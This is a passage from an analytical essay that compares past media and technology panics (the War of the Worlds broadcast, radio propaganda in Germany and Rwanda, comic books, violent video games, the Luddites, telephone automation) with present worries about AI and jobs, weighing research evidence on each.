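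If a million people had panicked, they should also have left traces. Socolow reports in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that nobody died, no suicide has been traced to the broadcast, and emergency room visits did not jump. Calls to the police rose in only a few places. The well-known picture of a farmer waiting for the Martians with his gun was posed for *Life* magazine. Telephone lines did jam in New York and some other cities, but Campbell notes that many callers only wanted to know whether the news was true, which is a rational question. Some rang CBS to praise the show. A Long Island newspaper telephoned 50 people during the evening and reached four listeners, none of them upset, according to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*.

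The most forceful critics, the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, wrote in 2013 that "almost nobody was fooled", in an article quoted in Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic*. In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (2018), they put the number of Americans who fled outside at fewer than 50, drawing on research by the historian A. Brad Schwartz. Their case against a mass panic is convincing, but "almost nobody" goes too far. If 2% of the 130 million Americans were listening, and one listener in five was frightened, as in Cantril's figures, the play frightened about half a million people. That total may be too high, because the interviews took place after newspapers had spread the story, and some people may have remembered more fear than they had felt. Still, the surveys make it hard to deny that many listeners were briefly fooled,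 though very few of them seem to have done anything dramatic about it.

Listeners also frightened people who had not heard any of the play. Campbell describes people who caught part of the broadcast and then burst into churches, theatres and taverns to warn everyone inside. Those they warned could not turn a dial to check whether other stations were reporting an invasion.

The newspapers had their own reasons to believe in the panic. Radio was overtaking them as Americans' source of the latest news, and Welles had given them an opportunity to call it irresponsible. The *New York Times* lectured radio on its "adult responsibilities". Campbell adds that the papers dropped the story after a day or two, which would be odd if the country had been in uproar. Cantril's book then gave the story of the panic academic standing, and historians and textbooks repeated it for decades. The alarm over radio's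 effect on its listeners was more out of proportion than the listeners' own reaction to the play.

People who cite past panics in the argument about AI usually know them from accounts like these. The same habits that lead people to exaggerate a new danger can lead them to exaggerate an old panic. The Martian broadcast illustrates how journalists and scholars overstate the power of a medium, but it is weak evidence that the public was foolish.

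### Propaganda in Germany and Rwanda

The fear that a single voice could command millions was older than Welles's play. In 1935 Cantril and Allport imagined a "wizard seated in a central palace of broadcasting" whose commands might one day reach every country at once. But they also described an evangelist in Boston who drew more people than his hall could hold, so his managers put the rest in a hall below, where they heard him through a loudspeaker. When he asked everyone who was glad he was in town to raise a hand, nearly 1,500 people upstairs did, but only two downstairs. The collection upstairs brought in silver and banknotes, while the one downstairs brought in copper and nickel. The keenest followers may have gone upstairs first, so the comparison isn't perfect, but hearing him through a loudspeaker clearly did not make the people downstairs obedient.

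*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas of Germany that had good access to radio with areas that did not, in the last years of democracy and the first years of Nazi rule. It found that the effect of radio depended on who controlled it. After the democratic government began broadcasting political news favourable to itself, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, radio began to carry Nazi propaganda, and it won the party votes in the campaign for the last competitive election that March. Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities.

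The propaganda was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, and it tended to backfire where antisemitism had been weak. The study doesn't show that radio brought Hitler to power. The Nazis had already become the largest party in 1932, before they controlled the stations. Comparing areas can show whether listeners shifted more than non-listeners, but not how German politics would have gone without radio.

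The most disturbing evidence comes from Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority led the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority between April and July 1994. A private station with close ties to the government, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi, referred to them as cockroaches and made clear that nobody would punish the killers. Few rural Rwandans read newspapers, so radio was most people's only source of news. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders of instigating genocide.

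*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated the broadcasts' effect by comparing similar nearby villages whose reception differed because hills blocked the signal to some of them. The study measured how much of each village had reception and how many villagers the authorities later prosecuted for violence in the genocide. Where coverage was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much coverage typically varied between villages, about 12% to 13% more people had taken part.

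Hills might also affect violence in other ways, for example by making a village harder for militias to reach. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore repeated the test with a station that did not incite genocide and found that its reception made no difference to the violence. This suggests that the content of RTLM's broadcasts mattered, rather than the terrain or radio reception itself.

Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station was responsible for about 51,000 of the 509,000 people prosecuted, or 10%. About 22,000 of those 51,000 belonged to militias or were their accomplices. Only 6,000 of this group joined in because of reception in their own village, and the other 16,000 because people in neighbouring villages could hear the station. He suggests that the broadcasts won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. If he is right, the broadcasters still needed people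 on the ground, much as the evangelist needed to be in the room with his audience.

The 10% is a share of the participants, not of the deaths. Militias were a small minority of the perpetrators but probably did most of the killing. The station accounts for more than a quarter of the militia participation in the records, so its share of the deaths may have been higher than 10%. Prosecution records are also an imperfect count of the guilty, and the estimate assumes that the organisers would not have found another way to spread their message without RTLM.

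Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, thought the station's role was more limited. He concluded that it set off a small number of attacks, spurred on some key people and reinforced what local leaders were already saying. In his account, the messages had their effect because of the violence around them. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), which discussed an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, objected that a comparison of villages cannot disprove this. All the villages were in a country at war whose government wanted the Tutsi dead, so the comparison shows what RTLM added in those conditions, not what it would have done in peacetime. The two accounts are compatible, because a broadcast can depend on a murderous government for its effect and still draw tens of thousands more people into the killing.

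An alarm can therefore be wrong about the harm it names while the same medium does serious harm elsewhere. The weak evidence against crime serials and the exaggerated accounts of panic over the Martian broadcast gave no reason to think radio was safe in the hands of a government that wanted to kill part of its population. A list of past panics that includes radio as a single false alarm leaves out RTLM.

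## Comic books and video games: what decades of research on violence found

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, many Americans blamed comic books for children's crimes, as others had earlier blamed radio serials. Suspicion then fell on television and song lyrics, and by the 1990s on video games. The best-known evidence against comics came from one psychiatrist's cases. Researchers have studied more than 100,000 video game players and still disagree about the results. People who call fear of AI a panic often count the fears about comics and video games as false alarms.

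### Wertham and the comic books

In 1953 American publishers sold 6.5 comic books for every person in the country, and more than 90% of children read them, according to *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, a University of Illinois account of research by Carol Tilley, who taught library science there. Some comics were full of crime, sex and gore, partly because publishers had begun writing for young men back from the war. Comics had no age ratings and children swapped them constantly, so stories meant for adults reached children too. Teachers, librarians and juvenile court judges had been complaining about comics since the 1940s.

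The loudest critic was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), he argued from his own cases that comics led children into delinquency. The *New York Times* praised the book, and the National Education Association named it book of the year. Wertham, who objected even to *Superman*, also told a Senate subcommittee that there were "no secure homes" as long as the crime comics industry existed in its present form, according to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 ruling on video games.

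Congress passed no law, and the governor of New York vetoed a state ban on selling certain comics to minors. But in 1954 the publishers censored themselves by adopting the Comics Code, which had strict rules on drug use, the punishment of criminals and respect for authority. The code all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), published by CBLDF, a group that campaigns against the censorship of comics. Superheroes survived with some changes. Batman got a girlfriend, Batwoman, to dispel Wertham's suggestion that he and Robin were a couple.

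Wertham's papers became widely available to researchers in 2010. Tilley searched them for the many letters he seemed to say librarians had sent him, and found perhaps a dozen. She then noticed that his case notes did not match his book, and published the differences in 2012.

In one case, a 15-year-old called Carlisle told Wertham that a comic book had taught him about burglaries and holdups. In Wertham's book, Carlisle's words appear to come from five different boys, and his remark that he had also learned about robbery from films is left out. Wertham blamed the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old, on crime comics and the jungle heroine Sheena. He did not mention that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home, or that she was a colleague's patient whom he had never met. He presented a third child as a devoted Batman fan, although the boy's favourites were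 *Superman*, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics.

Tilley concluded that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*), though she also told Boing Boing (2013) that he had left some of his evidence unaltered. Even accurate case notes could not have supported his conclusion, because when nine in ten children read comics, nearly every young delinquent will be a reader, whether or not comics cause delinquency. Tilley's discovery removes the most influential evidence against comics but doesn't prove them harmless, and Carlisle did say that he had picked up tips from one.

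### Video games before the Senate and the Supreme Court

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games. One of their main examples was *Mortal Kombat*, in which a player could tear out a beaten opponent's heart. The industry set up a ratings board the next year to avoid a law. The ratings tell parents what is in a game, whereas the Comics Code had restricted what publishers could print. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission found that the game industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping mature-rated products from children, though about a fifth of those under 17 could still buy mature-rated games.

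The alarm grew after a series of school shootings, especially the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado, whose perpetrators had played the shooting game *Doom*. In response to such shootings, the psychologists Anderson and Bushman reviewed the research in *Effects of Violent Video Games on Aggressive Behavior, Aggressive Cognition, Aggressive Affect* (2001) and argued that violent games increase aggression. Craig Anderson had played video games himself, and in *Media Violence Effects on Children, Adolescents and Young Adults* (2016) he recalls shooting Klingons in a *Star Trek* game at Stanford in 1979.

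The killers' taste in games is weak evidence of harm, as are the copies of *Werther* found with people who had killed themselves, because both the games and the novel were popular. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, found that 68% of British boys aged 14 and 15 had played at least one violent game in the past month.

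In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 2011 by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games count as free speech and that the United States has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, citing Grimm's fairy tales as an example. California therefore had to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

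California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It relied mainly on research by Anderson and a few other psychologists, which Scalia thought showed "minuscule" effects at best. In one experiment, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified in a similar case that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California had no plans to restrict.

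Scalia also listed earlier scares over dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books, and called the law the latest in a long series of failed attempts at censorship. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that this law was too vague but objected to the comparison, warning judges not to assume too quickly that an invention is just "some older thing" in a new form. His objection applies equally to the argument that fear of AI is another moral panic, because that argument holds only if AI resembles the earlier cases.

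The ruling left the scientific question open. California had the burden of proof, and the Court held that ambiguous evidence was not enough to restrict speech. Scalia conceded that violent games might present a problem and that perhaps none of the justices would let their own children play them.

### How researchers test for harm

Psychologists usually study aggression, meaning any behaviour intended to hurt someone, from insults and shoves to serious violence. Many who expect games to cause harm rely on the general aggression model. According to this theory, repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, and those thoughts make aggressive behaviour more likely.

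In a typical laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign people to play a violent or a non-violent game, often for only 15 minutes. Each player then competes in a test of reaction speed, supposedly against another person, and chooses how loud and how long a burst of noise the loser will hear. Random assignment lets researchers identify a cause, which is the great strength of this method. But subjecting someone to a burst of noise is very different from punching them, and researchers can score the test in many ways. Przybylski and Weinstein report that more than 125 papers have used it, with more than 155 scoring methods. Researchers who try several methods can end up reporting the one that gives the result they expected, perhaps without noticing.

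Violent and nonviolent games may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty, which can itself annoy players. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues controlled for difficulty and concluded that the effect of 15 minutes of play might be "small and indistinguishable from zero", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression*. They had to exclude many participants who had guessed the purpose of the experiment. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) ran a longer trial, reported in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, in which adults played *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful *The Sims 3* or nothing for two months. The violent game produced no significant change in aggression.

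Surveys that follow children over time come closer to testing what parents fear. Researchers ask about games and aggression, return months or years later, and check whether children who played more violent games became more aggressive than others who had started out equally aggressive. But these surveys can't rule out every other cause, and they often depend on what teenagers say about themselves. Some teenagers exaggerate both their gaming and their fighting, which makes the two appear linked.

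Crime statistics record real violence but cannot show which games an offender played. Opponents of the California law pointed out that juvenile violent crime had fallen by 36% while games became far more popular, a figure quoted in *Supreme Court*, a post from the free-market think tank CEI. So large a fall is hard to reconcile with games being a major cause of crime, but other changes could easily have hidden a small effect. Critics of comics also argued from crime trends in the 1950s, when juvenile crime was rising.

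An American Psychological Association task force reviewed research from 2009 to 2013 and found a link between violent games and aggression. It found too little evidence of a link with delinquency or crime, according to *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*, a study of violent television. The research offers little support for the fear that followed Columbine, and the remaining dispute is mostly about milder aggression.

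### What the studies found

The largest meta-analysis, *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (Anderson and colleagues, 2010), combines experiments and surveys. *Video games do affect social outcomes* (Greitemeyer and Mügge, 2014) reached a similar result. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a leading critic of this research, objected that many studies had tested university students, although the worry was about children. His *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children* (2015) therefore included only studies of children and adolescents.

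Two later teams combined only studies that had followed young people over time. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (*Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression*, 2018) concluded that violent games increase aggression. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, 2020) used many of the same studies and concluded that any effect was too small to matter. In the most detailed recent survey, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (*Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy*, 2024) questioned Czech adolescents four times, six months apart.

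The table gives correlations or closely related measures. Zero means no link between violent games and aggression, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Study | Evidence | Link with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | More than 130,000 people of all ages | About 0.2 |
| Greitemeyer and Mügge | 98 studies, 36,965 people | About 0.2 |
| Ferguson | 101 studies of children and adolescents | 0.06 |
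| Prescott and colleagues | 24 studies over time, more than 17,000 people | 0.11, or 0.08 with more controls |
| Przybylski and Weinstein | 1,004 British teenagers | 0.08, or 0.01 with controls |
| Drummond and colleagues | 28 samples over time, about 21,000 people | 0.06 |
| Lacko and colleagues | 3,010 Czech adolescents | 0.24 between players, none over time |

Estimates of the effect on aggression mostly shrink when researchers follow the same children over time and account for how aggressive they were at the start. Publication bias may also explain part of the difference. When Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the 2010 data, they found signs of bias that the original team had missed, and their corrected estimates were smaller.

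Przybylski and Weinstein tried to avoid these problems. They published their analysis plan before collecting data, used official ratings to measure the violence in each game, and asked parents or carers about the teenagers' behaviour. Teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time on games were more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.25. The researchers show how easily they could have reported this as their main result if they had not published a plan.

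*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed Przybylski and Weinstein's data and found a link after all. It objects, among other things, that they controlled for too much by holding constant the teenagers' own account of how aggressive they were. If games make a teenager more aggressive, his answers will reflect that, so holding them constant removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The criticism is fair, but it can't explain why the correlation was only 0.08 before they added any controls. The new analysis also involved choices of its own, including a different measure of violent gaming.

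The Czech survey separated differences between adolescents from changes within each one, which earlier studies had often mixed up. Adolescents who generally played more violent games were more physically aggressive than others. But when individuals played more violent games than was usual for them, they were no more aggressive than usual six months later. This suggests that lasting differences between the adolescents, such as temperament or family, explain the link. The survey's main weakness is that only 1,052 of the 3,010 participants answered the fourth round.

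The dispute resumed over these data too in January 2026. In *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), Teng and Bushman criticised the missing answers and the statistical model. Their own analysis also found a positive link between violent games and aggression when comparing different players, but a negative link when following the same player over time. In June, in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied that the results varied with the method but did not consistently support the general aggression model. Neither team found that adolescents in this sample became more aggressive when they played more violent games.

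In *Time spent playing two online shooters has no measurable effect*, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues used the game companies' records of how long 2,580 people played, rather than relying on players' memories. They found that time spent on the two games had no measurable effect on aggressive feelings. The study covered only feelings, though, and only people who already played those games.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means

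Suppose researchers rank 200 teenagers by how much they play violent games, call the top 100 heavy players and the rest light players, and then rank all 200 by aggression. If gaming and aggression were unrelated, about 50 of the heavy players would be in the more aggressive half. With a correlation of 0.1, about 53 of the heavy players would be in that half, compared with 47 of the light players. The split would be 56 to 44 with a correlation of 0.2, and 52 to 48 with 0.06. These figures assume that both traits follow a bell curve. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in aggression that is associated with gaming, which is 1% for a correlation of 0.1.

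Drummond and colleagues call any link below 0.1 too small to be meaningful, partly because flaws in a study can produce a link of that size. In the Czech survey, for example, being a boy had a coefficient of 0.41 with violent gaming and 0.27 with physical aggression. Multiplying these gives 0.11, so the difference between boys and girls could produce a correlation of about 0.1 even if the games had no effect. Good studies allow for sex, but other differences are harder to measure. Drummond and colleagues found an average link of only 0.01 in the studies that followed the most good practices, such as independent ratings of the games. The link was also slightly weaker in studies that followed children for longer, although harm that built up over years of play should have made it stronger.

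Researchers on the other side reply that a small effect on millions of players can do a lot of harm. Suppose 23,000 of every million teenagers are aggressive enough to cause serious trouble. If games raised everyone's aggression by a tenth of a standard deviation, that number would rise to about 29,000, though no parent would notice the average change. A correlation of 0.1 would imply such an increase if all the teenagers played one standard deviation more. The calculation holds only if games cause the aggression and affect the most aggressive teenagers as much as everyone else. Children may well differ in how they react, as Thierer objected. Dartmouth's *Children’s Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018) reports that Prescott's team found the effect varied between ethnic groups.

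Statistics alone can't determine how large an effect must be to matter. One reviewer of Drummond's paper wanted to count effects as small as 0.04 as meaningful, while another wanted a threshold of 0.2. Scientific American quotes Jay Hull, one of Prescott's co-authors, calling their effect "relatively small" but "not inconsequential", and another psychologist, Johannes Breuer, saying that effects below 0.1 count as trivial. The two sides' estimates from studies over time are close, at 0.06 and 0.08 to 0.11. They disagree less about the size of the link than about whether games cause it and whether a link so small should worry anyone.

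If violent games turned ordinary children into killers, as the original alarm held, there should be much clearer evidence of it than these results provide. The claim that violent games have no effect at all also goes too far, because a slight effect on everyday aggression remains possible.

### Gaming disorder and loot boxes

Worries about addiction to games have gained more support. In 2019 the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its International Classification of Diseases, in an edition that took effect in 2022. People with the disorder lose control over their gaming, put it before other interests and daily activities, and keep playing despite the harm. The gaming must also seriously impair their lives, normally for at least a year. A teenager who plays every evening but keeps up with friends and schoolwork does not qualify. This standard is much stricter than the one Mary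 Preston used in 1941, when she found more than half of her young radio listeners and cinemagoers addicted.

The disorder seems to be rare. In 2017 Przybylski, Weinstein and Kou Murayama applied similar criteria, proposed by American psychiatrists, to surveys in four countries. They estimated that between 0.3% and 1% of the population might qualify for a diagnosis.

Espen Aarseth and other researchers had urged the World Health Organization to drop the diagnosis. They argued that it rested on poor research, borrowed too much from the criteria for drug addiction and gambling, and could stigmatise millions of healthy players. Some people play excessively because they are depressed or anxious, so for them treating the gaming may miss the real problem. But clinics see patients who cannot stop playing, and those patients need help whether gaming is the illness or a symptom of another one.

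The worry about gambling concerns loot boxes, packs of virtual items that players pay for without knowing what they will get. In 2018 David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed more than 7,000 players and found that those who spent more on loot boxes had more severe gambling problems. A 2021 meta-analysis put the correlation at 0.26. In the earlier example, that would place 58 of the 100 heaviest spenders in the half with more gambling problems, against 42 of the other 100. Drummond and Sauer, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had dismissed the link between games and aggression, so they were not simply hostile to games.

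Belgium's gambling regulator declared in 2018 that some loot boxes broke the country's gambling law. Critics of such measures object that the surveys cannot show whether loot boxes lead people into gambling or attract people who already gamble too much. The second explanation would weaken the case that games create new gamblers, but it would also mean that game companies earn a good part of their loot box income from people with a gambling problem.

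## Machines and jobs: from the Luddites to AI

Critics of comic books and video games worried about the people who used them. Labour-saving machines threaten people who may never use one, because an employer can buy the machine and do without the worker. People fear both that machines will leave most people without work and that they will ruin particular workers, such as weavers or telephone operators, even if everyone else does well. Andreessen has remarked that the fear has recurred for hundreds of years and never come true. He is right so far about mass unemployment, but machines have ruined particular workers many times.

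### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North smashed machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men the following January for crimes that included an attack on a mill and the murder of a mill owner.

Few Luddites objected to machines in general, though "Luddite" has since become an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire themselves worked on knitting frames, which were already two centuries old. They attacked employers who used frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and paid less than the customary rate. The Yorkshire Luddites were mostly croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy shears. They had more reason to fear the machine itself, because the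 shearing frame did their job, and their trade all but disappeared within a generation.

The Luddites feared for their own trades and did not predict that most people would lose their work. Britain's workforce roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851. Some economists nevertheless came to accept that the workers had a point. David Ricardo had earlier thought that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he wrote that the labourers' belief that it often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

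The handloom weavers suffered on a much larger scale. Mechanized spinning at first raised their pay, because the mills produced more yarn than the existing weavers could use. Then the power loom mechanized weaving too. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and only about 43,000 by 1850. Those who remained earned less than half of what weavers had earned in 1805. The power loom made recovery impossible, but it was not the only cause of the decline. Partly because so many people had crowded into the trade, pay had already fallen steeply by 1813, when the country had only about 2,400 power looms.

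Workers in general also waited a long time to benefit. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker in Britain with the real wage, or pay adjusted for the cost of living. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | 90% | 123% |

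By 1840 wages were about 23% lower than they would have been if they had kept pace with output since 1780. Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by then. Over the same period, profits rose from about 20% of national income to more than 40%.

Allen argues that the new technology raised the demand for capital and so made it more profitable. Its owners saved much of their profits and invested them in more machines and buildings, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. On this account, the same process of industrialisation produced both the long stagnation in wages and the recovery.

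Other economic historians dispute this. Gregory Clark believes that workers' incomes rose faster than output, though Allen finds his figures unconvincing. Nicholas Crafts agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their wages, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages kept up with productivity when he measured them against the prices of the goods workers made, rather than the goods they bought. That fits an older explanation, which Allen plays down, that wars, bad harvests and grain tariffs made food expensive. If Crafts is right, machines contributed less to the stagnation in wages than Allen thinks. Either way, pay can hardly rise for decades even when nearly everyone has a job, a harm that is easy to miss in a debate about unemployment.

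### Predictions of mass unemployment

The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than new uses for it. He called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and work perhaps 15 hours a week. Keynes was therefore hardly an alarmist, although people often cite him as one. Within three years, about a quarter of American workers had no job, but the main cause was a collapse in spending. Mass unemployment disappeared during the Second World War, even though the machines stayed in use.

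In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They warned that computers and automatic machines were creating an economy that "requires progressively less human labor". They expected that jobs would no longer be a reliable way to share out income, so they proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income. American unemployment fell from 5.2% that year to 3.5% in 1969, helped by a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War.

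Congress set up a national commission on automation, which reported in 1966. It blamed unemployment mainly on slow growth in demand and concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". But it accepted that machines displaced particular workers, and recommended public jobs for people who could not find others, a minimum family income, and help with retraining and moving.

The next famous estimate came in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford reported that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine learning experts first judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using features such as how much each occupation depended on persuasion, originality or manual dexterity, and applied it to 702 occupations. An occupation counted as high risk if the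 model gave it a more than 70% probability of being automatable.

Frey and Osborne's figure described what machines might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate or how many new ones would appear, but many readers took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers did, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk. They reasoned that a bookkeeper who also deals with clients is harder to replace than her job title suggests.

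American unemployment fell from 7.4% in 2013 to 3.5% in early 2020. That refutes the popular reading of the 47% figure, but it hardly tests the original claim about what machines could do. The model's ranking of occupations now looks doubtful in places. It gave writers and software application developers only about a 4% chance of automation, and AI is now especially capable in both fields.

### How total employment can hold while some workers lose

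Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain these outcomes by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. A new machine takes over some of them, which reduces the demand for workers, an effect called displacement. The machine also makes something cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the money they save on other things, and either can create jobs. Businesses also invent new tasks for people. Employment rises or falls depending on which of these effects is larger, and the theory does not guarantee that they will balance.

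Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, including 100 telephone operators, and a new exchange eliminates 80 of the operators' jobs. Cheaper calls leave residents with more to spend in cafés, which hire 30 more people. Local firms find new uses for office staff and hire 50 more typists.

| Job | Weekly pay | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | $100 | 100 | 20 |
| Typist | $100 | 100 | 150 |
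| Café worker | $70 | 100 | 130 |
| All other jobs | $100 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Total employment hasn't changed, and average pay has fallen by less than 1%, from $97 to $96.10. But suppose that of the 80 operators who lost their jobs, 15 become typists, 25 go to work in cafés and 40 find nothing. The other 40 new jobs go to people who had no job before. Together the 80 operators used to earn $8,000 a week and now earn $3,250, a loss of 59%. An economist who looked only at the totals could truthfully report that the exchange had caused no unemployment, even though it had ruined some of the operators.

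### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened when AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States, replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches. The operators, most of them young, white, American-born women, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With a dial telephone, callers did this themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, exchanges serving more than half of the American network changed to dialling, one city at a time.

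The gradual changeover made it possible to compare cities that had switched with similar ones that had not. The main analysis covered 2,846 smaller cities, where all subscribers usually changed to dialling at once, and 261 had switched by 1940. When a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Operating had provided only about 2% of jobs for women of that age, but for many it was a brief first job. The change may have removed that option for 10% to 15% of women in the most affected age groups.

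To find out what happened to the operators themselves, the researchers traced them from one census to the next. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers identified them using family trees that members of the public had put on a genealogy website. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, to see how many would have left the job anyway, and with very similar working women in the same city, to see whether local work had become scarcer for everyone.

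Ten years later, operators from the cities that switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, while others, especially older women, had left the workforce. Many operators would have stopped working after a few years anyway, which limited the average loss. The women who had hoped to make a career of it lost the most. Because censuses are taken only once a decade, the study can't show when any later recovery happened.

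Young women who reached working age after the change fared much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, and the limited wage data show no significant fall in their pay. More became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers had found new tasks for the available workers. Cheaper telephone service seems to have contributed little. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand.

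The automation of telephone switching is the best historical evidence that both sides of the argument about automation can be right. It is encouraging about mass unemployment, because telephone operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs probably will under AI. But the switches replaced only one occupation, and Feigenbaum and Gross point out that AI could affect a far larger share of employment.

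### What has happened to jobs since ChatGPT

By the autumn of 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. Unemployment was 4.2% in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), though employers added only 29,000 jobs that month. In October the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, again found no clear link between AI use and employment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

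The evidence about young workers is more worrying. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for how each firm was doing overall. Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

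The team's August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extended the data to June and found that the gap had widened to 19%. Exposed occupations employed only 810 young people for every 1,000 they would have employed had they kept pace with other occupations. Some of the other 190 may have found different kinds of work. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment fell most where people used AI to replace tasks, and held steady or grew where they used it to assist workers.

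It isn't certain that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, and when they allow for remote work and higher interest rates, which rules out several other explanations. But it shrinks when they allow for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a weaker market for graduates in general. Some of the decline also began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers therefore describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

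Other data show a similar pattern. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, shows that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing jobs faster than others.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such deterioration among graduates as a whole. They used the monthly government survey of households to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for their first jobs. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared it with earlier summers. It did not jump, and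 it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but had not begun to search, whom official statistics do not count as unemployed.

These findings can be reconciled. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a hospital's accounts office adds to the gap in the payroll study but counts as employed in the household survey. A rise that is not statistically significant can also be real but too small for the survey to detect. On the available evidence, AI has probably made some first jobs harder to get, without yet leaving large numbers of graduates out of work.

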